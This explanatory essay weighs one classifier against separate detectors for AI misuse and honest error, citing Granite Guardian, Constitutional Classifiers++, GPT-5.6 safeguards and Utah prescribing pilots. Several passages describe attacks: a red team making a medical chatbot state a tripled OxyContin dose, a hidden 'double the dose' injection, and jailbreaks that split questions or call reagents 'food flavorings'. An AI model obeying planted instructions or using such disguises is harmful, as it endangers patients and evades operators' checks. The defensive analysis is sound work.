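# Should one classifier police both malicious misuse and honest error?

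## Misuse, honest error and the layer that screens for them

Companies that run AI chatbots usually put automatic checks on both the user's messages and the model's replies. Most of these checks are classifiers, which score how well a piece of text fits a class such as "harmful" or "wrong". The classifiers and the rules for acting on their scores form a moderation layer.

An operator can use a screening layer to stop people who try to do harm with an AI system, and to catch bad answers given to people who mean no harm, such as an invented court case or a drug dose that is too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, rates filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse. The same kind of software, at the same point in a conversation,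 can therefore serve both purposes. It is less obvious whether one classifier should do both jobs, because they call for different judgements about the same text.

### One exchange, step by step

When someone asks a question about a medicine, a classifier scores it before it reaches the model, often along with the earlier conversation. The model then answers or declines. (Developers also train models to refuse some requests, so a model can refuse without a classifier being involved.) Another classifier scores the answer before the user sees it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes such moderation models as filters wrapped around the main model. An operator can update these filters quickly without changing the model, which is much of their appeal. But they cover only the categories on their list, which they learned from a finite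 set of labelled examples, so they miss subtler harms.

Large deployments add screening stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a layer built for biological, chemical and cyber danger. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches one of those topics. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety identifies what kind of threat, if any, the response poses, and blocks the response when the risk is high. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. When the activations resemble those that precede a harmful answer, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check confirms or rules out harm.

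After screening, the operator can let the answer pass, attach a warning to it, or correct it, for instance by sending the draft back to the model with the fault marked. It can also block the answer outright, or fall back to a less capable model instead of refusing the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a fallback for biology questions, and Anthropic makes the switch visible to the user. As a last resort, the operator can act on the user's account. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a set level of risk for closer review, and may restrict or ban them. Some misuse shows only as a pattern across many conversations that each look innocent.

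When the score exceeds a threshold, the system takes an action, which need not be a refusal. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents, a classifier that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to one that uses more, and the system as a whole refused only 0.05% of queries.

### A wrong dose and a poisoner

Two invented cases show how different the two jobs are. In the first, a man with weak kidneys asks a chatbot how much of his heart medicine he can safely take in a day. The chatbot gives him twice the safe amount, and he ends up in hospital. Neither he nor the company meant any harm. This is honest error, a false or harmful output that nobody involved intended.

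Someone else asks the same chatbot the same question about the medicine. This time the answer is accurate, and the person uses it to judge how much to slip into an uncle's food. This is malicious misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm or manipulating it so that it harms someone.

The two prompts could match word for word. The answer the patient gets is wrong, and a pharmacist could discover this by looking up the drug, without knowing anything about the man's motives. The answer the poisoner gets is accurate, which is part of what makes it useful for the crime, so a perfect fact-checker would approve it. Checking whether answers are true can therefore catch honest error, but catching misuse requires judging the purpose of the request.

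Neither question is easy. On truth, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls, who asks a chatbot whether she should take warfarin, a blood thinner. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke from the heart condition, but her kidney disease and falls raise the risk of internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor would need time to judge the chatbot's answer. If she leaves out the kidney disease, she can get an answer that is right for most people but dangerous for her.

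Purpose is even harder to infer from text. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why beneficial and harmful biology look alike, and adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research.

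In practice, a misuse classifier often screens for subject matter rather than purpose, which is harder to judge. Anthropic's biology classifier blocks clearly harmful content, content with both good and bad uses, and a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign. A virologist and a terrorist who type the same sentence get the same result. Distinguishing them requires something else, such as the account's history or a programme that verifies professionals and gives them wider access. Similarly, many error detectors check groundedness, meaning whether the documents given to the model support its answer. Groundedness is easier to establish than truth, but a grounded answer can still be wrong, as when it faithfully follows an outdated leaflet and harms the patient.

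### Misuse, mistakes and misalignment

Safety researchers had drawn a similar distinction between misuse and error before anyone applied it to classifiers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the risks of advanced AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

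Shah and colleagues group harms this way because different harms need different remedies. Against misuse, they propose restricted access and monitoring, including classifiers that output a probability of harm. Mistakes have no adversary behind them, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work: testing, more capable models, gradual deployment, keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes, and "shields" that verify an action before the system takes it. This gives some support to people who would keep the detectors separate, but the support is weak, partly because a shield is itself a kind of screen. Shah and colleagues also consider only harms severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole, not errors like a wrong dose for one patient. They judge mistakes much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm on that scale, and leave them out of the paper's scope.

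Shah and colleagues also define what a system "knows" very broadly. Their definition includes any cause of harm that one could in principle predict from the model or its training, even if the model could not put that cause into words. Suppose a patient guesses at a dose and the chatbot agrees because the people who rated its answers during training liked agreement. Shah and colleagues would class this as misalignment. But nobody intended the wrong dose, so it still counts as honest error, and checking the dose against the drug's label would catch it in the same way. A model that knowingly deceives people, in the everyday sense of the words, is a third problem, outside the choice between one classifier and two.

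Bengio and colleagues divide the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is again harm that somebody intends. A malfunction is any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) to scenarios in which AI escapes human control. The two schemes define misuse in nearly the same way but disagree about which other categories to include. For screening, "misuse" is therefore the more stable label, while "error" needs a definition each time of what is wrong and by what standard.

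Prompt injection can make malicious misuse look like honest error. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that an AI system will later read. For example, a page about heart medicines might contain a hidden line telling any chatbot to double the dose. A patient who asks about the dose in good faith then gets a wrong number and can't tell that somebody intended it. A classifier that reads only the patient's prompt will find nothing suspicious. A check on the truth of the answer might well catch the false dose, but without detecting the attack. The two detectors therefore don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of harm, and any design has to settle which one is responsible for cases like this.

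### How to read a detector's score sheet

Arguments about classifiers depend on a few measures. The table shows a hypothetical detector's results on 1,000 exchanges, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all cases that really belong to the class: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
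- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector catches: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Newcomers are often confused that almost three in four of this detector's alarms are false, even though it correctly classifies 90% of harmful exchanges and 95% of harmless ones. This happens because harmless exchanges are so much more common.

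Raising the threshold would remove some of the 49 false alarms but would probably lose some of the 18 catches. Lowering it would do the reverse. The other way to reduce false alarms is to build a classifier that separates the classes better. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, and the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use content.

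### Three things "merging" can mean

Merging the screening of misuse and error could mean that the two share a score, a model or a response, and each option has different drawbacks.

A detector with one score rates how bad each exchange is, whatever the reason, so an operator cannot tell from the score whether it has found a poisoner or a wrong dose. Using one score can also make the detector look better than it is. Suppose that 18 of the 20 harmful exchanges in the table involve wrong doses and 2 involve poisoners. A detector that caught every wrong dose and missed both poisoners would still have a sensitivity of 90%.

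A single model can judge both misuse and honest error but report them separately. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for AI agents, comes close to this. It uses one language model as a classifier to screen both inputs and outputs, and its output check covers unsafe responses, leaked secrets and "hallucinated capabilities", where an agent claims to be able to do something it cannot. The paper gives practical reasons for using one model: it is simpler to deploy and maintain, and it interprets the agent's limits consistently across inputs and outputs. Neither reason requires combining the judgements about misuse and error into a single score.

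Separate detectors for misuse and error can still trigger the same response, such as a refusal. A shared response can work against one of its purposes. Falling back to a less capable model makes sense for a suspected poisoner, since that model offers less help. But a patient who got a wrong dose from the stronger model needs a corrected answer or a pharmacist. Sending that patient to a weaker model makes little sense, because weaker models tend to make more mistakes. Among the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI found that the larger ones generally did better on factual accuracy.

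The choices are partly independent, since one model can produce separate scores for misuse and honest error, each with its own response. But a single score, used alone, doesn't distinguish between the two, so cases with the same score must get the same response.

Supporters of one classifier would have a single system score every exchange for harm, whether from misuse or error, and act on that score. Supporters of separate detectors would build one system for misuse and another for error, each with its own training data, threshold and response. Supporters of a shared layer with separate decisions would run every exchange through the same machinery, perhaps even the same model, but give each kind of harm its own score, threshold and response.

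## The case for one classifier

Supporters of one classifier argue that error and malice can cause the same harm. A patient who takes twice the safe dose of a heart medicine needs the same hospital care whether the chatbot made a mistake or somebody tampered with it. They also argue that software can rarely determine what a user intends, that two specialised tools can both miss some harms, and that one model costs less and runs faster than several. An attack on a medical chatbot in early 2026 shows how far these arguments are correct.

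### A tripled dose of OxyContin

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented this as the first US programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals. That month Mindgard, a British firm that tests AI systems for security flaws, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the researchers got the chatbot to accept invented regulatory news as fact. It then stated the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, triple the typical level for most adults. The researchers also got it to repeat a false claim that the authorities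 had suspended COVID-19 vaccines.

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had not tested the system Utah uses. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that the Utah system can renew only drugs a patient already takes, from a list of 190, and that it checks doses against outside clinical databases. Doctronic excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes. Pavelle mainly argued that unsafe text from a chatbot does not authorise a prescription. Utah's Office of AI Policy said it had known of such risks before the pilot began and planned for them with layered safeguards and physician oversight. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, answered that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed.

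These replies are good answers to the fear that a manipulated chatbot will issue dangerous prescriptions, but they apply less to someone who already has the pills at home and reads a wrong dose on the public chatbot.

If the chatbot had produced the 30-milligram figure by itself, with no attack, the text would have been the same, and a check that compares the dose with a reference limit would stop it in either case. A check that reads only the output must give identical outputs the same result, whatever caused them. An operator who builds one dose check against attackers and another against mistakes has therefore built the same check twice. Doctronic's account of the Utah system fits this reasoning, since comparing a dose with a drug database doesn't require knowing why the dose is wrong. The company also runs a "guardian" layer that monitors conversations for both risky behaviour and medical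 emergencies.

The reference limit has to come from a source the user can't alter. A groundedness detector would pass the tripled dose if the documents it checks against included the invented regulatory news. The limit also has to fit the patient. Some people who have taken opioids for a long time need more than a typical dose, and a fixed ceiling would block correct answers to them. A dose check also wouldn't catch the vaccine claim, which contains no dose. So the case supports using one check for one kind of falsehood, regardless of cause, which is narrower than using one classifier for everything.

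### When nobody can read the intent

Mindgard's researchers deliberately manipulated the chatbot to expose a flaw. A classifier built to detect malice would have had to label a conversation with hostile methods but a harmless aim. Supporters of a single classifier conclude that an operator should stop guessing at motives and score how much harm the text could do.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) gives this some support. It compared 33 existing systems that screen prompts and answers, from small purpose-built filters to general-purpose chatbots asked to judge whether a text is harmful. Some of the test prompts were harmless requests dressed up as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than a quarter of these on average. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the real attacks but also flagged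 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. The detectors seem to flag prompts that look like attacks, whether or not the request is harmful.

The single-classifier approach did worse on prompt injection. A dedicated detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. Waibl and colleagues note that they had prompted the general models to look for harm, not injection, and that a better prompt might narrow the gap. But the single classifier is supposed to work by checking for harm, which can miss a hidden instruction that looks harmless when read alone.

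### Harms that fall between two tools

Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers in their test were factually correct. They say a supervision system's job is to classify intent and content, "not to audit factual accuracy". That limit is reasonable for a benchmark of misuse filters, but a clinic that bought the top-ranked filter would still have nothing to catch a wrong dose, and might not realise it.

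In *CareGuardAI*, Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about medical chatbots, arguing that existing tools treat clinical safety and hallucination in isolation and so miss their combined effect on patients. In their own system, one language model rates each answer for both risks. It keeps the ratings separate because an answer can be correct but unsafe for the person asking, or cautious but wrong. The system releases an answer only if each rating is 2 or lower. Requiring every answer to pass both tests closes the gap left by existing tools without needing a single score.

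Supporters of one classifier can also point to official hazard lists that mix the two kinds of harm. The list from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, includes both violent crime and "specialized advice", which covers unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, law and money. A classifier trained on the whole list would screen for requests for help with a murder and for overconfident answers about the blood thinner warfarin, and could give both the same label, "unsafe".

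This precedent is weaker than it looks because the category depends on the type of advice, not its accuracy. *OneShield* (2025), for example, describes a set of detectors for language models, one of which labels text as health advice if it explicitly recommends a course of action. Such a detector would give the same label to advice to take the right dose and advice to take double that dose. An operator can use the label to add a warning or send people to a pharmacist, but not to find errors.

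### Granite Guardian

IBM's Granite Guardian comes closest to one model for both misuse and error. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Granite Guardian* as the first unified model to cover harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucination. The hallucination checks are for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them, and they test whether the documents are relevant, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question.

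Each call to the model uses a template that starts with an instruction to act as a safety agent. The template then includes the text to examine, such as a user's message or a retrieved document with the answer based on it, and a definition of one risk in ordinary words. The model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the text is harmful under that definition. Because the definition is just text, an operator can replace it with another, even for a risk that was not in the training data.

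The score comes from the probabilities behind the reply. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. IBM takes the 20 likeliest tokens, adds up the probabilities of all the variants of "yes" to get Y, does the same for "no" to get N, and calculates:

probability of risk = Y / (Y + N)

If Y is 0.63 and N is 0.27, the probability of risk is 0.70. The operator decides how to handle each level of risk. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* suggests reviewing content that scores between 0.4 and 0.7, and flagging or restricting content that scores 0.8 or higher.

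IBM trained the same model to detect harm and hallucination, but used different data for each. For harm, three people independently labelled each of 7,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They then labelled another 1,000 where an early version of the model gave its least certain predictions. IBM also generated jailbreaks, and harmless questions that look alarming, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. For hallucination, IBM took public collections of questions and documents, kept the correct answers as good examples, and used a language model to write plausible wrong ones.

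### How well the single model does

Padhi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.871 on harm for the larger version, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best of Meta's Llama Guard models, which screen for harmful content, got 0.841 on the same data.

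An AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it can hide how the detector performs at the threshold an operator picks. At a false positive rate of about 10%, Granite Guardian caught 68% of the harmful examples. If 20 of 1,000 exchanges were harmful, it would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 98 harmless ones.

On hallucination the average AUC was 0.854 across nine datasets. Here Padhi and colleagues compared it with models that check only groundedness:

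| Model | Built for | Parameters | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Groundedness only | 7 billion | 0.873 |
| Granite Guardian | Harm, jailbreaks and hallucination | 8 billion | 0.854 |
| WeCheck | Groundedness only | 0.4 billion | 0.850 |
| ANLI-T5 | Groundedness only | 11 billion | 0.815 |

The broad model scored about two points below the best specialist and beat the other two specialists. This supports using one model, since also covering jailbreaks and violence seems to have hurt its performance only slightly. But the models differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of merging.

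Version 4.1 of Granite Guardian came out in April 2026. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports F1 scores on harm, which combine precision and sensitivity, of 0.79 for version 4.1 in its faster mode and 0.81 for version 3.3. On groundedness, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of supported and unsupported answers classified correctly) was 0.760 for version 4.1 and 0.761 for version 3.3. The large gains were in applying criteria that users write themselves. On one test of such criteria, balanced accuracy rose from 0.458 to 0.844.

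IBM Research compares version 4.1 only with earlier Granite Guardians on harm and groundedness, so the evidence comparing Granite Guardian with specialist models is older. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* states that the models can match specialised hallucination detectors, and IBM reported in its documentation that they were still in the top three of a public hallucination leaderboard in October 2025. Waibl and colleagues, who have no stake in the product, tested version 3.3 on harmful prompts. It caught 93.1% of them, with a false positive rate under 1%. The leader was Qwen3Guard, a guard model built for harmful content, which caught 94.9%. The difference is small but statistically significant.

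### One model, one risk per call

Granite Guardian checks for one risk per call, so an operator who wants to know whether an answer is harmful and whether it is grounded has to call the model twice and gets two scores. Its umbrella category, "harm", merges violence, social bias and several other risks into one verdict but excludes hallucination. Because IBM's single model still scores harm and hallucination separately, its results provide little evidence about a classifier that gives one score for misuse and error together.

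An operator could try to build one classifier for both misuse and error by writing a criterion such as "this answer could injure someone, either because it is false or because it helps an attacker". IBM Research has tested user-written criteria, but they were mostly rules about the form and content of a reply, such as putting it in quotation marks.

Developers of a newer medical model made a similar choice. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents a single model that screens medical answers for dangerous errors, breaches of rules and ethical problems. Each call takes the answer, the patient's context and a stated scope, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a reason. The same answer can be safe under one scope and unsafe under another. The developers give a good reason for sharing the model: judgements in all three areas draw on the same medical knowledge. For example, detecting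 a wrong dose and detecting a poisoner both require knowing how much of a drug is too much.

Efficiency is a weaker argument for one classifier than it first appears. Operators can run separate detectors at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one. Narrow detectors can also be very small. WeCheck came within 0.004 of Granite Guardian's AUC on hallucination with a twentieth of the parameters, and IBM itself recommends a 38-million-parameter detector for hate, abuse and profanity where cost or speed is tight. A shared model does save memory and upkeep. In Granite Guardian 4.1, the criterion comes after the conversation, so a server can in principle process the conversation once and reuse that work for several criteria. But the full saving, one call instead of several, requires a single merged score.

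### Merged and specialist detectors compared

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between one classifier and several. Mo, Wen and colleagues collected 32,460 samples and labelled the unsafe ones with 15 categories. They trained single guard models on all the categories, and each of five specialists on one group of categories. In the specialist system, a router (itself a classifier) decides which specialists read a conversation.

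The largest specialists beat a single model of the same size in four of the five groups when tested on their own categories. The biggest lead was in the safety of AI agents, where the specialist had an F1 score of 93.6 and the single model 83.1. The single model won on social risks, by 74.2 to 71.8. Most of the specialists' lead disappeared in the complete system, where a router chose which specialists to use. That system's average F1 across categories was 71.0, compared with 70.5 for the best single model. When the task was only to label conversations safe or unsafe, both approaches were right 89.2% of the time. On conversations from sources that neither system had trained on, the specialists were right 87.1% of the time and the single model 84.8%.

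For an operator whose only response is to block, these results favour the single model, which is simpler and about as accurate on familiar material. Specialists helped more with identifying the kind of harm, which an operator needs to know if a poisoner and a misinformed patient should get different responses. The specialists' largest lead was on agents, which may also matter because one of the problems Mo and colleagues have in mind there, an agent that deletes emails without permission, is closer to honest error than to a request for a weapon.

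*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) describes a smaller comparison, in which language models classified text after reading a few labelled examples. When one prompt covered several kinds of harmful content, the models caught about as much of it as with a separate prompt for each kind, and sometimes more. But they also flagged substantially more harmless text. The paper attributes this to the mixed examples, which teach the models a broader idea of harm that includes innocent cases. More detailed definitions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

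Both comparisons merge different kinds of unsafe content, and neither includes a hallucination dataset. No published experiment appears to compare a merged detector with separate detectors for misuse and honest error on the same traffic. Such an experiment would need exchanges labelled for both problems and would have to report sensitivity to each at the same false positive rate. Until someone runs it, claims that merging helps or hurts accuracy are extrapolations.

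### Where "same output, same check" stops working

The argument from identical outputs works when the answer is false, as in the Doctronic case, because the danger is that someone will believe it. It doesn't work for the poisoner, because an honest patient should get the same accurate answer. The rule that made a second dose check redundant was that identical outputs must get identical results. Under that rule, a check that reads only the output has to pass both the poisoner's answer and the patient's or block both, so even a single dose check is useless here.

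A supporter could correctly reply that separate detectors would face the same problem if they read the same text. A single classifier could also read the account's history, but the argument about identical outputs would then no longer support it. It would have to weigh evidence about a person's purpose as well as evidence about a drug, and the only reason left to combine the two in one score would be convenience.

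One score can also rank cases in the wrong order. A mistake in an answer to a patient adds to the danger, but a mistake in a poison recipe may save the victim. A classifier that adds "false" and "helps an attacker" into a single total would give a botched recipe a higher score than a working one.

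## The case for separate detectors

Supporters of separate detectors first argue that the two jobs need different evidence. Catching a poisoner requires signs of intent, while catching a wrong dose requires a drug label or another outside source. Developers would also have to train and test the two detectors differently, since only the poisoner tries to evade detection. Anthropic and OpenAI both run misuse detectors that don't check facts, and Anthropic has described one of its own in unusual detail.

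### Constitutional Classifiers++

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards a chatbot against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its training starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. In the example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the chatbot should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains the classifier on them, so the company doesn't have to wait for real weapon-makers to appear in its traffic.

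An earlier version of Anthropic's system used one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers, and attackers exploited their separation. Some split a forbidden question across several functions in code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to reagents as "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless when classified without the question. Anthropic replaced both with a single "exchange" classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. The new system needed 50% more computation.

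To bring the cost down, Anthropic added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the chatbot computes anyway as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, evaluating this formula takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about 8 billion operations per token.

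Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same harmless sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that sentence towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest for harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

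In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the job. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores. For a month from December 1, 2025, the researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real queries without acting on them. The 0.05% refusal rate, or about five in every 10,000 queries, comes from this trial. Anthropic describes it as the rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all refusals, so some of the refused queries may have been real attempts at misuse.

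Testers also spent about 1,736 hours red-teaming the system, which means trying to break it so that its developers can fix it. Anthropic gave them eight questions about weapons and offered bounties of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In roughly 198,000 attempts the testers found one such attack, after 30 hours of work, and nobody got all eight answers at that level of detail. This is good evidence, though it doesn't rule out a break by someone more skilled. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a field) against the version just before this one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

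### The truth of the answer

Nothing in this system checks whether an answer is true. The training labels mark content that the chatbot should refuse to give, such as information about weapons, and a mistaken dose of heart medicine doesn't fall into that category. If the chatbot tells the man with weak kidneys to take twice the safe amount, a classifier that works as designed will let the answer through.

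Preventing misuse and preventing honest error can even require opposite tests of success. Disguising a request tends to make a chatbot's answers less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. That drop is welcome to someone defending against weapon-makers, because an attacker who gets through still gets poor advice, but it is a serious failure for someone trying to prevent honest error.

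Anthropic combines the probe with the stronger classifier by averaging their logits, which are scores on a scale where 0 means a 50% chance of harm and higher numbers mean a greater chance. Averaging works because both scores are estimates of the same thing. An operator who used the same weights, 0.55 and 0.45, to combine a misuse detector with an error detector could miss errors. A wrong dose might score −6 for misuse (almost certainly not an attack) and +4 for error (98% likely to be wrong). The average is 0.55 × (−6) + 0.45 × 4 = −1.5, or a probability of about 18%, so the wrong dose goes through. Taking the higher of the two scores would fix this, but it requires keeping the two judgements separate.

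The argument from training data is less decisive. Researchers have also trained probes on activations to detect false statements, so the technique isn't specific to misuse, but the method of producing labels doesn't carry over. For misuse, developers can list the forbidden subjects in a constitution and have a language model generate as many conversations about them as they need. No list of rules can specify the safe dose of every medicine for every patient, so somebody has to supply those facts and keep them up to date.

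### GPT-5.6: blocking misuse, measuring error

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, split the work in a similar way. The blocking layer first sorts conversations by topic, so an ordinary question about heart medicine would presumably go no further than that stage. For the two larger models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI trains and tunes separate classifiers to read each model's activations, because activation patterns differ from one model to another.

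OpenAI tested this layer on a deliberately difficult mix of real and artificial conversations and measured a sensitivity of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. But the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. The institute could see the monitor's reasoning and labels, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

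OpenAI handles factual error differently. It took conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, removed identifying details, and had the new models answer again. It then measured how often each model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Sol made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it depends on users noticing the mistake, and a patient who believes a wrong dose won't report it.

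The misuse system can stop an answer while the chatbot is writing it, whereas the error measurement helps OpenAI train better models. That may be the right choice for a general chatbot, which has no drug database to check every answer against. But it also shows a practical weakness in the case for separate detectors, because a company can accept that the two jobs are different and still build only one detector.

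OpenAI trains the model's own biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the other. Anthropic's researchers found that the probe and the stronger classifier made more independent errors than two ordinary classifiers did, although all of them were trained on similar data. These are good reasons to have several detectors, but in both cases the detectors target the same harm, so neither case shows that an operator should use separate detectors for misuse and error.

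### Groundedness and abstention

Operators can do a good deal about honest error without any theory of what the user wants. The most common method is to check groundedness. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers from the leaflet for a heart medicine. A groundedness checker typically works through these steps:

1. It splits the answer into separate claims, such as "the usual dose is one tablet a day" and "you can take it with ibuprofen".
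2. For each claim, it finds the passage in the leaflet that bears on it most closely.
3. A model scores whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. It combines the scores into a result for the whole answer.

When an error detector combines its results for individual claims, averaging can hide a serious mistake. If three out of four claims have support, the average is 75%, which sounds respectable even when the unsupported claim is the dose. For medical answers, it makes more sense to score the whole answer by its worst claim. The operator can then send the answer back for correction with the faulty claim marked, which a general "harmful" score wouldn't allow.

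The checker never looks at the user's purpose, so it does nothing to stop the poisoner, whose answer the leaflet fully supports.

Abstention is another option: the system declines to answer, or passes the question to a person, when it isn't confident enough. How confident it should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Say a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and saying nothing is worth 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p)c is above 0, which means:

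p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer whenever it estimates its chance of being right at more than 50%. If a mistake does 19 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 95%. This works only if the estimates are accurate, so that answers rated at 95% are right about 95% of the time.

Abstention does almost nothing against misuse, because many dangerous facts are in textbooks and a chatbot can be entirely confident about them. A misuse filter has to stop some answers because they are right, while the rule above stops answers that may be wrong. If an operator used one threshold for both, higher confidence would strengthen the case for answering the patient but might also make the answer more useful to the poisoner.

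### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A prescribing service can go further and limit the mistakes its AI can make. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult verifies their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

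The AI in Utah's acne pilot chooses from treatment pathways that Nolla approved in advance, all of them for medicines that go on the skin, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It doesn't treat severe acne. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients are referred to a clinician if they don't get the results they want or need another kind of medicine. A mistake within these limits can still hurt someone, for example through an allergy, but the system can't prescribe an opioid.

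Human review starts strict and loosens in stages. These are the terms in Nolla's announcement, as ABC News reported them:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One checks a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

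ASCO AI in Oncology gives somewhat different terms, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic also began with human review. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, clinicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI could approve more by itself.

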